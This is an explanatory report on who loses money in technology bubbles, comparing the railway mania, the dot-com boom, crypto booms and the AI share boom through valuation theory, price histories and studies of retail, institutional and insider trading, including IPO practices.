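# Who loses in technology bubbles: ordinary workers and investors in the dot-com, crypto and AI booms

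## What a technology bubble is, and the booms compared here

A technology bubble is a period when the price of shares or other claims on a new technology is well above what its future earnings could justify, because buyers hope to sell at a higher price. British railway shares went through one in the 1840s, internet and telecommunications shares in the late 1990s, and crypto tokens (tradable units recorded on a shared digital ledger called a blockchain) in 2017 and again in 2021. Shares in companies that build or supply artificial intelligence (AI) rose steeply from 2023 and fell in the autumn of 2026, and investors disagree about whether this is also a bubble.

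A bubble can form around a technology that works. Radio changed daily life, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was the leading radio maker and broadcaster of the 1920s. *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch's 2019 study of technology booms, gives the price of one RCA share as $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Counting dividends, investors who bought at the peak did not break even until the 1960s, by which time RCA earned most of its money from television.

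### Fundamental value, and the part of a price it cannot explain

Economists usually start from an asset's fundamental value: the sum of the cash its owner can expect to receive, with later payments discounted.

P = Σ E[D_t] / (1 + r)^t, summed over the years t = 1, 2, 3, …

D_t is the cash the asset pays in year t, which for a share means dividends. E[D_t] is the average of the possible payments, weighted by how likely each is. The discount rate r is the yearly return investors demand for waiting and for bearing risk. At 9% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $42 today. If a share trades at $150 and P is $100, the remaining $50 is the bubble, and the owner can recover it only from a later buyer. Bitcoin and gold pay their holders nothing, so on this formula their whole price depends on resale, or on whatever holders think their use as money is worth.

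Nobody can observe E[D_t]. Past payments are a fair guide to it for an old company, but the estimate for a young one depends almost entirely on an assumed growth rate. If payments grow at a constant rate g forever, the sum simplifies to P = D_1 / (r − g), where D_1 is next year's payment. At a discount rate of 9%, an old company that will pay $7 a share next year, with payments growing 2% a year, is worth $100 a share. So is a young company that will pay $1 a share next year, with payments growing 8% a year.

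| | Growth one point lower | Growth as assumed | Growth half a point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old company | $87.50 | $100 | $107.69 |
| Young company | $50 | $100 | $200 |

The same small change of mind takes an eighth off the old company and half off the young one. The old company will deliver about 49% of its value in the first ten years, the young one about 9%, so the young company's price is almost entirely a guess about the distant future. (No real company grows at 8% for ever. A model in which growth slows down gives a smaller gap between the two, in the same direction.)

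In February 2000 the online toy shop eToys traded at $86 a share. Goldfarb and Kirsch note that this price valued the company at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, the largest toy retailer with physical shops. An investor could justify that price only by assuming many years of very fast growth. eToys filed for bankruptcy about a year later.

Uncertainty about growth can also raise a share's price, even when investors are behaving rationally. Suppose the young company's growth is equally likely to be 7.5% or 8.5%. The share is then worth either $67 or $200, and the average is $133, a third more than the $100 it would be worth if growth were certain to be 8%. If growth turns out to be 7.5%, the price halves. The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in 2006 that this effect could account for much of the high price of technology shares in the late 1990s. If they are right,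 a crash after a boom does not prove that the earlier price was a mistake.

For this reason some economists would drop the word. Eugene Fama, who did most to establish the theory that market prices reflect the available information, has complained that "bubble" has no formal definition and drives him nuts. The financial historians William Quinn and John Turner report his objection in *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of their 2020 book *Boom and Bust*. They avoid the problem by borrowing a definition from the historian Charles Kindleberger that refers only to prices: a long, steep rise followed by a collapse. This definition makes past bubbles easy to count, but it also means that nobody can be certain of a bubble until it has burst.

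Goldfarb and Kirsch call any rise and collapse a "boom and bust episode", and keep "bubble" for those where there is evidence that investors were fooled. This means either that many newcomers bought without any means of judging the price, or that buyers relied on silly arguments. Otherwise, they treat the crash as the result of reasonable bets that went wrong. The distinction matters for policy, since a government might want to protect people from being fooled but has less reason to protect them from bad luck. But someone who put a year's wages into RCA in September 1929 suffered the same heavy loss whether or not the episode counts as a bubble.

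### Why new technologies draw speculation

Hard-to-value companies always exist, and most never set off a mania. Quinn and Turner compare a bubble to a fire, which needs oxygen, fuel and heat. The oxygen is marketability, meaning how easily people can buy and sell the asset. Marketability improves when the law permits trading, when investors can buy a small piece, and when buyers are easy to find. Shares are more marketable than houses in all these ways, and crypto tokens are more marketable still because they trade day and night in tiny fractions.

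Money and credit fuel bubbles. Cheap loans let people buy with borrowed money, and low interest on safe assets pushes savers towards risky ones. Walter Bagehot, later editor of *The Economist*, joked in 1852 that the English would sooner put their careful savings into a canal to Kamchatka than accept two per cent interest.

Heat, in the comparison, is speculation, which means buying an asset only to sell it at a gain. Early speculators make large profits, which attract other buyers, and the new money pushes the price up further. Many of the newcomers are novices who buy because the price is rising. Professionals may also buy, knowing that the asset is overpriced but expecting to sell it to a "greater fool".

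Sceptics can bet against the asset by short selling, which means borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Their selling could bring the price down, but it is risky. A short seller's loss has no upper limit if the price keeps climbing, whereas a buyer can lose only what he paid, so a sceptic who is right too early can go bankrupt before the crash.

For Quinn and Turner, the spark that starts a bubble is either government policy or a new technology. When it is a technology, a few firms that use it make unusual profits and their shares jump. Traders who follow rising prices then buy in, and more companies go public, including some that only claim to use the technology. Press coverage draws in the wider public, as does talk of a new era in which the old methods of valuation no longer apply. The bubble ends when credit tightens, new buyers run out, or bad news changes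 people's expectations. Even a small fall in prices can end it, since many holders bought only because prices were rising.

Quinn and Turner's account is persuasive as history but weaker as a forecasting tool, because all the conditions are present to some degree in any modern market. They admit that no set of measurements can replace judgement about when those conditions have become excessive.

### Technologies that spread without a bubble

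A study that looks only at bubbles cannot show what causes them, since the same features might turn up just as often in quiet times. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore collected major innovations whether or not a mania followed. The book's table of contents puts the number at 58, though the publisher's summary has 88, covering 150 years. Some of these technologies became important without a bubble. Four features separated the cases:

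- Investors were highly uncertain about how the technology would make money, and who would make it.
- The technology made a good story, so that many investors came to believe the same thing about it.
- The public could buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on that one technology.
- Novice investors were present in large numbers.

The University of Maryland's *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* explains the third of these, which is the least obvious, with electric cars. Tesla and General Motors both make them, but an investor excited by the idea will buy Tesla, because General Motors also has other business built up over a century.

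Few ordinary households could have lost money on early telephone shares, whatever happened to the price, because the public could not buy them. Goldfarb and Kirsch found that the early Bell companies sold their shares privately. In 1879 National Bell could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100. A few months later, after a settlement with its rival Western Union, the last batch sold for $600 a share. Although this rise resembles a mania, just 338 people owned 8,500 of the shares, and 12 of them held more than half. The average "small" holder had over $1,100 in the company at face value, about three years' pay for an American worker.

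Bell shares became easier to buy in 1881, and the two scholars pieced together their later prices from old Boston newspapers. The shares rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, fell to $150 by the summer of 1884, and recovered to between $200 and $230 by the end of the decade. The scholars leave open whether this was a bubble. On price alone it comes very close, because the shares doubled and then lost 49% within three years. But someone who bought in October 1881 and held until the end of the decade still came out ahead. A price chart alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an episode did. It helps to know who held the shares and whether they could afford to wait.

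Goldfarb told Maryland Today, the university's news site, that all four features fit both the railway mania and the dot-com boom. They fit crypto at least as well, since a token is close to a perfect pure play. AI was a partial exception for some years, because the public could buy shares in Microsoft or the chipmaker Nvidia but not in the laboratories that train the leading models. By December 2026, however, shares in Anthropic, one of those laboratories, traded on the stock market, as did shares in "neoclouds", companies that rent out computing power for AI. The prices of pure plays also swing more. On 4 December 2026, after disappointing revenue figures from OpenAI, the Nasdaq Composite index of mostly technology shares fell 2.4%, while the neocloud CoreWeave fell 12.2%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*.

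### Installation, deployment and the hype cycle

Two well-known accounts treat the crash as part of a longer process that ends well. The economist Carlota Perez, in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), divides each technological revolution since the 1770s into two periods of two or three decades. In the first, installation, financiers invest far more in the new industry and its infrastructure than current demand can support, and the period ends in a frenzy and a crash. In the second, deployment, established firms and governments put the infrastructure to wide use and the gains spread through the economy. Perez places the British railway mania and the dot-com boom at the same stage of two different revolutions.

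Quinn and Turner agree that some bubbles are useful because they lead people to start companies and provide money for projects that more cautious investors would have refused. But the people who benefit during deployment are often not the people who paid for installation. For example, the trains running in 1870 did not repay a railway investor who had lost his savings in 1847. Perez's scheme also rests on only five revolutions, and their turning points are much easier to date afterwards than at the time.

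The more popular picture is the hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time that the research and consulting firm Gartner has drawn since 1995. A new technology rises from an "innovation trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", then climbs a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner's analysts use their judgement to place each technology on the curve.

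Many technologies do not follow the curve. In 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture investor, reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts and counted more than 200 technologies, about 50 of which appeared in only one year. Only a handful moved through the stages in roughly the expected order. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of innovations complete the whole course, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never leave it. Investors face a further problem because the curve describes a technology, not any company's shares. Radio, for example, reached its plateau decades before buyers of RCA shares got their money back.

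### The price paths

Kindleberger's definition at least makes it possible to set the episodes side by side.

| Episode | What people bought | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Shares in railway companies, often with only a deposit paid | Roughly doubled, 1843 to 1845 | By half or more, by 1850 |
| Dot-com | Shares in internet and telecommunications companies | Nasdaq Composite up about 600%, 1995 to 10 March 2000 | 78%, by October 2002 |
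| Crypto, first boom | Bitcoin, and new tokens that start-ups sold to raise money | Bitcoin from about $1,000 to $19,783, during 2017 | 84%, to about $3,100 in December 2018 |
| Crypto, second boom | Bitcoin, thousands of other tokens, accounts at crypto lenders | Bitcoin from about $6,200 to $67,600, March 2020 to November 2021 | 76%, to about $16,000 in November 2022 |
| Crypto, third boom | Bitcoin, increasingly through stock-market funds | Bitcoin from about $16,000 to $126,198, November 2022 to 6 October 2025 | 68%, to $40,907 on 5 December 2026 |
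| AI | Shares in chipmakers, cloud companies and, lately, AI laboratories | Nasdaq-100 from about 10,900 to 31,361, end of 2022 to October 2026 | 13.7%, by 30 November 2026 |

The railway figures are the roughest. According to a review from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, Quinn and Turner chose their twelve historical cases, which include the railway mania, mainly by looking for a price that doubled and then halved in under three years, with a large effect on the economy.

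Bitcoin fell 15% in 48 hours to $50,330 on Friday 4 December 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026), as investors worried that advances in AI could break the encryption that protects it. Early the next day it reached the low in the table, which comes from EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026). Bitcoin has survived while other tokens have collapsed, so a table of typical tokens would look much worse than this one. Luna, for example, once traded as high as $119.51 but fell almost to zero in May 2022.

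The AI row differs from the others because the fall is small so far. Its end-of-November figure comes from EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026), and the index was still about 7% up on the year. The Nasdaq-100 also includes many companies that have little to do with AI. Narrower markets have already crashed. South Korea's main share index, more than half of which consisted of two memory-chip makers, dropped 44% in 40 days in June and July 2026, and by October China's STAR 50 index of technology companies had lost 40% since July. By Kindleberger's definition, those two look like burst bubbles, but the American AI boom so far does not. Economists' statistical tests for a bubble in progress have a mixed record.

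These percentages don't show what a typical investor earned or lost. In the dot-com boom, someone who bought $100 of the index at the start of 1995 had $700 at the peak and about $154 after the crash. Someone who bought $100 at the peak had $22 left and needed a gain of 355% to break even. Their results differed only because of when they bought. Studies that traced individual accounts can show which kind of investor was more common.

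### Ordinary people, and losses on paper

In this report, ordinary workers and investors are people who had no special access to investments. They include retail investors, who invest their own savings; employees without founders' stakes, who may hold some shares or options but depend mainly on their wages; and pension savers, who often hold shares in the boom's companies without having chosen them. In late 2025 five technology companies made up 30% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so a worker whose pension tracked that index had 30 cents of every dollar in those five. Insiders are founders, early employees, venture funds and others who got a stake before the public could buy. The groups overlap, since an early engineer at a successful start-up can be both an employee and an insider.

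A fall in price hurts any of them more if they have to sell. An investor who buys a share for $100 and watches it drop to $22 has a paper loss of $78. She realises the loss when she sells, and until then the price may recover or fall further.

Realised losses can be far smaller than paper losses. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Realized Losses Hit $5 Billion in a Single Day*, reports that bitcoin holders realised $5 billion of losses in one day of the December crash and $9 billion over two days. Analysts estimate such figures from the blockchain by comparing the price when a coin last moved with the price when it moves again, which is imprecise because people also move coins without selling them. Even so, there are about 20 million bitcoins, and the drop from $50,330 to $40,907 alone took roughly $190 billion off their combined market value. Realised losses were a few per cent of paper losses because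 most holders didn't sell, and some who did had bought early enough to still make a profit.

Waiting for prices to recover after a crash works only if the asset survives and the owner can afford not to sell. The Nasdaq Composite passed its March 2000 peak again in 2015, and at 24,186 on 4 December 2026 it was nearly five times that level. Shareholders in Pets.com, which closed nine months after it first sold shares to the public, had no such recovery to wait for. A recovery that takes fifteen years is also little help to someone who retired in 2002, or who lost a job in the crash and had to sell shares to pay the rent.

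## Who bought late and who sold early

Suppose investor A buys ten units of an asset at $10 each. The price rises to $90, and A sells all ten to investor B, who expects it to rise further, but it falls to $20 and stays there. The price has doubled since A bought the asset, yet A has gained $800 and B has lost $700.

The two results add up to $100, which is what the ten units gained in value. The sale itself created no wealth, and $700 of A's profit came out of B's savings. Shareholders as a group may have more to divide, because a company can earn profits and pay them out. Bitcoin earns nothing, so its holders as a group can take out only what later buyers put in.

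### The asset's return and the investor's return

Now suppose the rise took one year and the fall another. The asset's own return was 41% a year, since $10 growing at 41% for two years makes $20. A third investor, C, bought ten units at $10, watched them reach $90, and bought ten more. She put in $1,000 and ended with 20 units worth $400. Her money-weighted return is the single yearly rate r at which her payments, each counted from the day she made it, would have grown into what she ended up with:

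$100 × (1 + r)² + $900 × (1 + r) = $400

C lost about 58% a year. The asset doubled, but she lost more than half her money because she invested nine-tenths of it at the top. A fund manager advertising past performance would quote the 41% return.

For all investors taken together, sales from one to another cancel out. Their money-weighted return then differs from the buy-and-hold return only when money enters or leaves the whole group, as it does when companies sell new shares, which they tend to do when prices are high. The accounting scholar Ilia Dichev estimated in 2007 that the money-weighted return of investors in Nasdaq shares between 1973 and 2002 was 5.3 percentage points a year lower than the return from buying at the start and holding on.

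### When crypto's newcomers arrived

*Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (Auer, Cornelli and colleagues, 2022), a study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, uses phone app records because crypto exchanges rarely show researchers their customers' accounts. The data cover downloads and daily use of more than 200 crypto exchange apps in 95 countries from August 2015 to June 2022. Between August 2015 and bitcoin's price peak in November 2021, the price rose from $250 to $69,000, and the average number of people opening one of the apps on a given day rose from about 119,000 to more than 32 million.

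User numbers rose about two months after the price did, on average. A 1% higher price went with roughly 1% more daily users, and this barely changed when the economists allowed for share prices, gold, inflation and economic uncertainty. They conclude that most people came to speculate and few came to keep their money safe. But the link between price and users was stronger in countries with weak regulation and more corruption, so distrust of local institutions may have played some part.

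Nearly 40% of the users were men under 35. The economists also report that young men responded most strongly to the price, but this may reflect the size of the group. Their estimate counts the extra users for each dollar increase in the price, so a larger group will add more users even if everyone responds alike. Men under 35 outnumbered older men by roughly three to two, and their estimated response was larger by about the same ratio. The same problem affects the finding that Android owners, who tend to have lower incomes than iPhone owners, responded more.

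Newcomers also push the price up by buying, so a link between price and users does not show which caused which. To find out, Auer and colleagues looked for price falls that newcomers could not have caused. They found two that accompanied disruptions to bitcoin mining, the computing work that processes transactions and earns new coins. In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on mining and trading, and bitcoin's price fell 39% in the twenty days around the announcement. Miners in China had at one time done up to three-quarters of the world's mining. Many of them moved to Kazakhstan, where deadly riots in January 2022 interrupted their work, and the price fell by almost 20%.

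The economists found that the inflow of new users slowed by 30% after the first fall, excluding China, and by 15% after the second, excluding Kazakhstan.

These tests are useful, but they don't fully isolate the effect of price on newcomers. Part of the 39% fall came before the Chinese announcement, and Tesla stopped accepting bitcoin for its cars in the same month. News of a government crackdown could also put off newcomers in Brazil or Britain directly, whatever the price did. A separate statistical model of 57 countries suggests that the price and the number of users affected each other. An unexpected 15% rise in the price brought 3% more users at once, and the number kept growing for seven months. An unexpected 12% rise in users lifted the price by 6%, but that effect faded within two months.

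### How many of them lost money

The same study contains the most widely repeated estimate of crypto losses, that 73% to 81% of users had probably lost money by late 2022. Both figures come from simulations. The lower one is the share of users who downloaded an app when bitcoin cost more than $20,000, roughly its price in October 2022, and so would have lost money if they had bought that day and held on. For the higher one, the economists assumed that each user bought $100 of bitcoin in the month of the download and every month after. The median user in this simulation put in $900 and lost $431, or 48%.

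They could not see whether anyone bought anything. They had to assume that each user did, that the purchase was bitcoin, that nobody sold, and that each download was a different person. The last assumption is certainly wrong, because the apps had 565 million downloads, while one estimate (a low one) put the number of crypto owners in June 2021 at 220 million. Someone who bought in 2016 and installed a second app in 2021 would also be counted as a late buyer, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. Assuming that everyone bought bitcoin probably makes it too optimistic, since many other tokens did far worse. The $431 figure depends entirely on the assumed $100 a month, so it doesn't measure how many dollars people actually lost.

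*Crypto shocks and retail losses* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023) extended the data to mid-December 2022 and found that a majority of users in nearly every country had probably lost money. The proportion was especially high in Brazil, India, Pakistan, Thailand and Turkey.

Bitcoin's price has changed a great deal since then. At $20,000, the median user's remaining $469 was about 0.0235 bitcoin. If she bought no more and never sold, this is what happened to her $900:

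| Date | Bitcoin price | Value of her holding | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | about $20,000 | $469 | −$431 |
| November 2022 | about $16,000 | $375 | −$525 |
| 6 October 2025 | $126,198 | $2,959 | +$2,059 |
| 5 December 2026 | $40,907 | $959 | +$59 |

In October 2025 every user in the original data who had bought and held was in profit, because none of them could have paid more than $69,000. By 5 December 2026 those who had paid more than $40,907 were losing again. Their share must be below 73%, but it can't be calculated exactly from the published figures. A gain of $59 after more than four years is less than a savings account would have paid.

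The claim that three-quarters of crypto investors lost money was a fair estimate for late 2022, but it is out of date for people who held on, and the number who did is unknown. The estimate also leaves out everyone who first invested during the third boom. Bitcoin stayed above $40,907 from February 2024 until the crash of December 2026, so anyone who first bought in that period and still held bitcoin on 5 December had a loss.

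### Who sold to them

Bitcoin's public ledger shows how many coins are held in wallets (accounts) of each size. Auer and colleagues found that when the price rose, wallets with less than one bitcoin tended to gain coins, while those with more than 100,000 tended to lose them. They interpreted this as early investors cashing out at the expense of new ones. However, wallets with between 1,000 and 100,000 bitcoin, which also belong to very rich holders, showed no clear pattern, and price changes explained less than 1% of the movement in any group. The few wallets with more than 100,000 bitcoin have also mostly belonged to exchanges, which pool their customers' coins, so a wallet can't be treated as a single investor.

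The later BIS study looked at the days around two failures in 2022, the collapse of the token TerraUSD in May and the bankruptcy of the exchange FTX in November. Both times, more people than usual opened the big trading apps. Wallets with more than 1,000 bitcoin shrank, while smaller ones grew, and the smallest grew the most. Cornelli and colleagues summed this up as "the whales eat the krill", though no group's total holdings changed by more than about 2%. There is good evidence that small crypto investors bought late, but much less about who took their money.

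### The dot-com boom

Online brokers made buying stocks easy in the 1990s, as phone apps later did for crypto. Barber and Odean's *The Internet and the Investor* cites a count of 12.5 million online brokerage accounts opened between 1995 and the middle of 2000. In standard theory, professionals who saw these newcomers overpaying would have sold to them, or sold short, until prices came back down.

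Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, checked whether hedge funds did this. Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for institutions and the rich and, unlike most funds, can freely sell short. The two economists examined the quarterly shareholding reports required of 53 managers, chosen from lists published before 1998 so that funds that later failed stayed in the sample. They defined technology shares as those of the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales.

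When the market peaked in March 2000, the fund managers had 31% of their share portfolios in technology companies, compared with 21% for the overall market. They had cut back too soon, in early 1999, and then raised the proportion from 16% to 29% in the third quarter of that year, just before the steepest part of the rise. The reports leave out short positions, which could have offset these holdings, but the funds' monthly returns moved with technology shares in a way that rules out any large bet against them.

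The managers were better at timing their sales. They owned 0.54% of a typical technology company one quarter before its share price peaked and 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter, and they kept selling after that. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, but the data cover only twelve quarters, so some of that may have been luck.

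A model by Brunnermeier and Dilip Abreu gives one possible explanation for why managers buy shares they think are overpriced. In the model, no single fund is big enough to burst a bubble, so each does best by staying in until just before the others leave, but none knows when this will be. Managers who stayed out also risked losing clients. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy internet shares and sold nearly all his technology holdings in 1999. His clients withdrew about a quarter of one fund's assets in the last three months of that year, and he announced its liquidation in March 2000, as technology prices began to fall. Soros Fund Management went from under 20% in technology to about 60% in a single quarter and attracted new money. It was still heavily invested when prices fell, and its clients then withdrew some of their money.

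The 53 managers owned only about 0.3% of American shares, too little to move the market. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (Griffin, Harris and colleagues, 2011) covered nearly all investors. It combined institutions' reported holdings with Nasdaq's records of which broker handled each side of a trade, and sorted more than 500 brokers by the kind of client they served. The sample averaged 517 software and computer services companies. The table shows net purchases of those companies' shares, with dollar amounts calculated from the study's totals and percentages.

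| Buyer | January 1997 to March 2000 | April 2000 to March 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | $101 billion (63.6%) | $27 billion (36.4%) |
| Individuals, through mutual funds | $31 billion (19.4%) | $11 billion (14.6%) |
| Individuals, directly | $27 billion (17.0%) | $37 billion (49.0%) |

Investors of every kind could be net buyers at once because companies and their insiders kept supplying shares, but the mix of buyers changed. In the year after the peak, when the sector lost 73% of its value, individuals put more money directly into these companies than in the three years before the peak.

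The daily records show that institutions' net buying peaked on 7 March 2000. From then until the end of April, while prices fell by about a third, institutions sold and most groups of individuals bought, especially customers of discount brokers. Griffin and colleagues found a similar pattern around 580 peaks in individual shares. Institutions typically bought until the day before the peak and then sold, while individuals kept buying as prices fell.

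Some finance scholars also blamed the public for the rise. NYU Stern's *Letter from the Dean* proposed that optimistic individuals had crowded pessimists out of the market. Trading records support this for the smallest companies, where individuals did the buying, but not for the large companies that made up most of the sector's value.

Many institutions also lost a great deal. Among large companies, the shares that institutions had bought most heavily before the peak fell furthest afterwards. Much of the money they invested belonged to savers. When a mutual fund manager chose to move savers' existing money into technology, the study counted this as institutional buying, but the savers bore the loss. The 36.4% that individuals supplied during the rise therefore understates what ordinary people had at stake.

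### Riding a bubble in 1720

Professionals made money in the same way long before hedge funds existed. In 1720 shares in the South Sea Company, which had taken over much of the British government's debt, rose more than sevenfold and collapsed within the year. *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (Temin and Voth, 2004) follows the daily trades of Hoare's, a young London bank. Its partners thought the shares overvalued but bought them anyway, because they expected other people's enthusiasm to last a while longer. Unlike Robertson, they had no clients who might desert them, and nothing prevented them from selling short.

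In June 1720 South Sea shares made up 14% of the assets of Hoare's Bank. *Banking as an emerging technology* (Temin and Voth, 2006) reports that the bank valued them in its books at about £250 each, close to what it had paid, when the market price was £765. The partners sold while prices were still high, and in November 1721 they took out more than £27,000 of trading profits, about two-thirds of all the capital they had in the bank in 1720.

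Investors could profit without selling at the peak. The bookseller Thomas Guy sold his South Sea shares at an average of £420, about half the later peak, according to the magazine Financial History (2018). He had bought them over the years for less than a quarter of his selling price.

Other investors tried to profit from the bubble and failed. *Credit Provision and Stock Trading*, a study of every recorded trade in three major companies that year, shows that investors with loans tended to buy after prices had risen and sell after they had fallen, and that they made large losses. Hoare's may also have been more successful than most, because many London banks closed in those years and a bank that survives for three centuries is more likely to have kept its ledgers.

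### Every account in Shanghai

The best measurement of such transfers comes from the Chinese stock bubble of 2014–15, which had no particular technology behind it. The main index of the Shanghai stock exchange rose by more than 150% between July 2014 and 12 June 2015, when it reached 5,166. It fell to 2,927 by late August and ended the year at 3,539. *Wealth redistribution in bubbles and crashes* (An, Lou and Shi, 2022) uses the daily holdings of all 40 million or so accounts, which show directly who was buying and who was selling.

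They sorted households by the size of their accounts before the boom and compared what each group earned with what it would have earned by keeping its original shares. Accounts under 500,000 yuan (about $80,000), which made up 85% of the total, lost 250 billion yuan through trading, or 28% of the initial value of their shares. The largest 0.5% of accounts gained 254 billion yuan, or 31%. In the calmer years before the boom, such gains and losses were between 1% and 3% over a similar period.

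As a group, the small investors took 128 billion yuan out of the market during the rise, while the largest accounts put in 709 billion and then withdrew 473 billion after the peak. Most of the small investors did not lose by rushing in at the top. Moving into and out of the market at the wrong times explains about 40% of the transfer of wealth from small accounts to large ones, and the rest came from choosing worse shares. Accounts opened during the boom were more like the typical late buyer, and An and colleagues attribute about a third of the transfer to them.

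The small accounts' loss of 250 billion yuan is measured against what they would have had if they had done nothing. The index ended 2015 at least 70% above its starting level, so their original 880 billion yuan of shares would have gained roughly 600 billion if they had moved with the market. Even after subtracting the 250 billion, the group as a whole probably still made money, but much less than it could have, and the difference went to people who were already rich.

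Public records of who bought and sold are less complete for the AI boom. Small investors bought heavily in South Korea in 2026, when share prices there crashed. In the United States, where prices have fallen much less, it is too early to know who will turn out to have bought late.

### Whether ordinary people lost most

In the dot-com crash, wealthy households lost more in dollars than ordinary ones. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances found that 52% of American families owned shares in 2001, counting those in funds and retirement accounts, but most of them owned few. The economist Edward Wolff calculated from the same survey that the richest tenth of households held about 77% of all shares by value, and the bottom four-fifths about 11%. If all shares had fallen by the same percentage, the richest tenth would have borne about $77 of every $100 households lost.

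Losses are better measured against each household's wealth. Among middle-income families who owned shares in 2001, the median holding was about $15,000, and the median net worth of all middle-income families was about $62,500. For the tenth of families with the highest incomes, the figures were about $248,000 and $834,000. The S&P 500 fell by roughly another third before its low in October 2002. That would have cost a middle-income family with the median holding about $5,000, or 8% of median net worth, and a high-income family about $83,000, or 10%.

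This comparison is rough, since families who owned shares were richer than those who didn't, and some of the losses had already happened by 2001. But it does not support the idea that families in the middle lost a larger proportion of their wealth than those at the top. Nearly half of middle-income families owned no shares. The Federal Reserve's surveys show that the median family's net worth rose slightly between 2001 and 2004, because its main asset was a house and house prices were rising.

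The claim that ordinary people lose most is therefore false for the average household. It is closer to the truth for a smaller group that a median doesn't show, such as discount-broker customers who bought technology shares all through the spring of 2000, or people about to retire with most of their pension in those shares. The same percentage loss also hurts a poorer family more. A family with $62,500, most of it in the house, may need the $5,000 it lost for a new roof, while the high-income family will probably not have to change how it lives.

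### What patient holders got back

People who bought a broad index and waited recovered their losses. Someone who bought the Nasdaq Composite at its March 2000 peak of about 5,050 had gained about 6% a year before dividends by December 2026, while American consumer prices nearly doubled. Someone who bought at the start of 1995 gained between 11% and 12% a year. The S&P 500, which had fewer technology shares, passed its March 2000 level in 2007, fell back below it in the financial crisis, and passed it for good in 2013.

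Investors who kept buying recovered much faster. An investor who put $1,000 into the Nasdaq index at the peak and another $1,000 at the low of October 2002 needed the index to reach only about 1,825 to break even, which it did in September 2003. The second $1,000 bought more than four times as much of the index as the first. But she needed a spare $1,000 in October 2002, when companies were still laying people off.

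## How founders, funds and brokers sold to the public

Hedge funds and discount-broker customers traded in the same market in 2000, but founders and early investors own their shares before a market exists. They and their banks decide when to open that market and at what price, usually through an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. A stake passes from insiders to the public in five steps, and at each step someone earns money that they keep even if the shares later lose value.

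1. Founders sell part of the company to venture funds in private rounds. The funds' managers typically charge their own investors about 2% a year, whether or not the company succeeds.
2. The company hires investment banks, called underwriters, to find buyers and recommend an offer price. The banks keep a share of the proceeds, and in medium-sized American offerings this has usually been 7%.
3. The underwriters choose which clients may buy at the offer price. These clients can often sell within hours.
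4. Trading opens, and anyone with a brokerage account can buy at the market price. Brokers, exchanges and professional traders earn a little on each trade.
5. Founders, staff and early funds have usually agreed to a lock-up, a period (traditionally 180 days) in which they may not sell. When it ends, they can.

Most ordinary investors come in at the fourth step.

### First-day jumps in the dot-com boom

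The offer price is normally a little below the price at which the shares first trade. The discount rewards large investors for revealing how much they would pay, and it reduces the risk that the bank will be left with unsold shares. In *Why Has IPO Underpricing Changed Over Time?* (2004), Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter found that the average first-day rise was 7% in the 1980s, almost 15% from 1990 to 1998, and 65% in 1999 and 2000. In those last two years, companies gave up more than $60 billion by selling shares below their first-day market price.

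VA Linux, which sold computers running free software, offered its shares at $30 in December 1999. They opened at $299 and closed at $239.25. A client of the underwriters who got 1,000 shares at $30 and sold them at the open made $269,000, while whoever bought them had lost 20% by the close. A year later the shares cost less than $10.

In Ritter's records, companies that listed in 1999 and 2000 lost more than half their value, on average, in the three years after their first day of trading. At that rate, a share offered at $100 and worth $165 at the end of its first day would have fallen below $83, so even the favoured clients who bought at the offer price had to sell to keep their gain.

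### Favours, and praise from analysts

An allotment of shares in a popular IPO was an almost certain profit, and banks used allotments to win business, a practice bankers called spinning. Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, allotted shares in 21 IPOs to Bernard Ebbers, the head of the telecommunications company WorldCom, who made about $11 million on them. WorldCom paid Salomon more than $100 million in fees over roughly the same years.

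Xiaoding Liu and Ritter, in *The Economic Consequences of IPO Spinning* (2010), studied 56 companies whose executives received such shares from their company's underwriter. When these companies went public, their share prices rose 23 percentage points more on the first day than those of similar companies, which means they had sold their shares more cheaply. Only 6% of them changed underwriter for their next share sale, compared with 31% of other companies. The executives' profits were a small fraction of what their companies gave up.

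Other clients paid for IPO allotments more directly. In 2002, Credit Suisse First Boston agreed to pay $100 million after regulators accused it of taking 33% to 65% of some clients' IPO profits through inflated trading commissions.

The banks also employed the analysts who advised the public on which shares to buy. Henry Blodget, the best-known internet analyst at Merrill Lynch, privately called the internet company InfoSpace a "piece of junk" while Merrill was recommending it. Professional investors knew to discount such advice. *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (2007), by Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar, compared large and small trades after analysts' recommendations. Large traders bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". Small traders bought after both kinds of "buy" and did nothing after a "hold", as if they took the ratings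 literally. The paper inferred who was trading from the size of each trade, which is imprecise, but the two patterns are very different.

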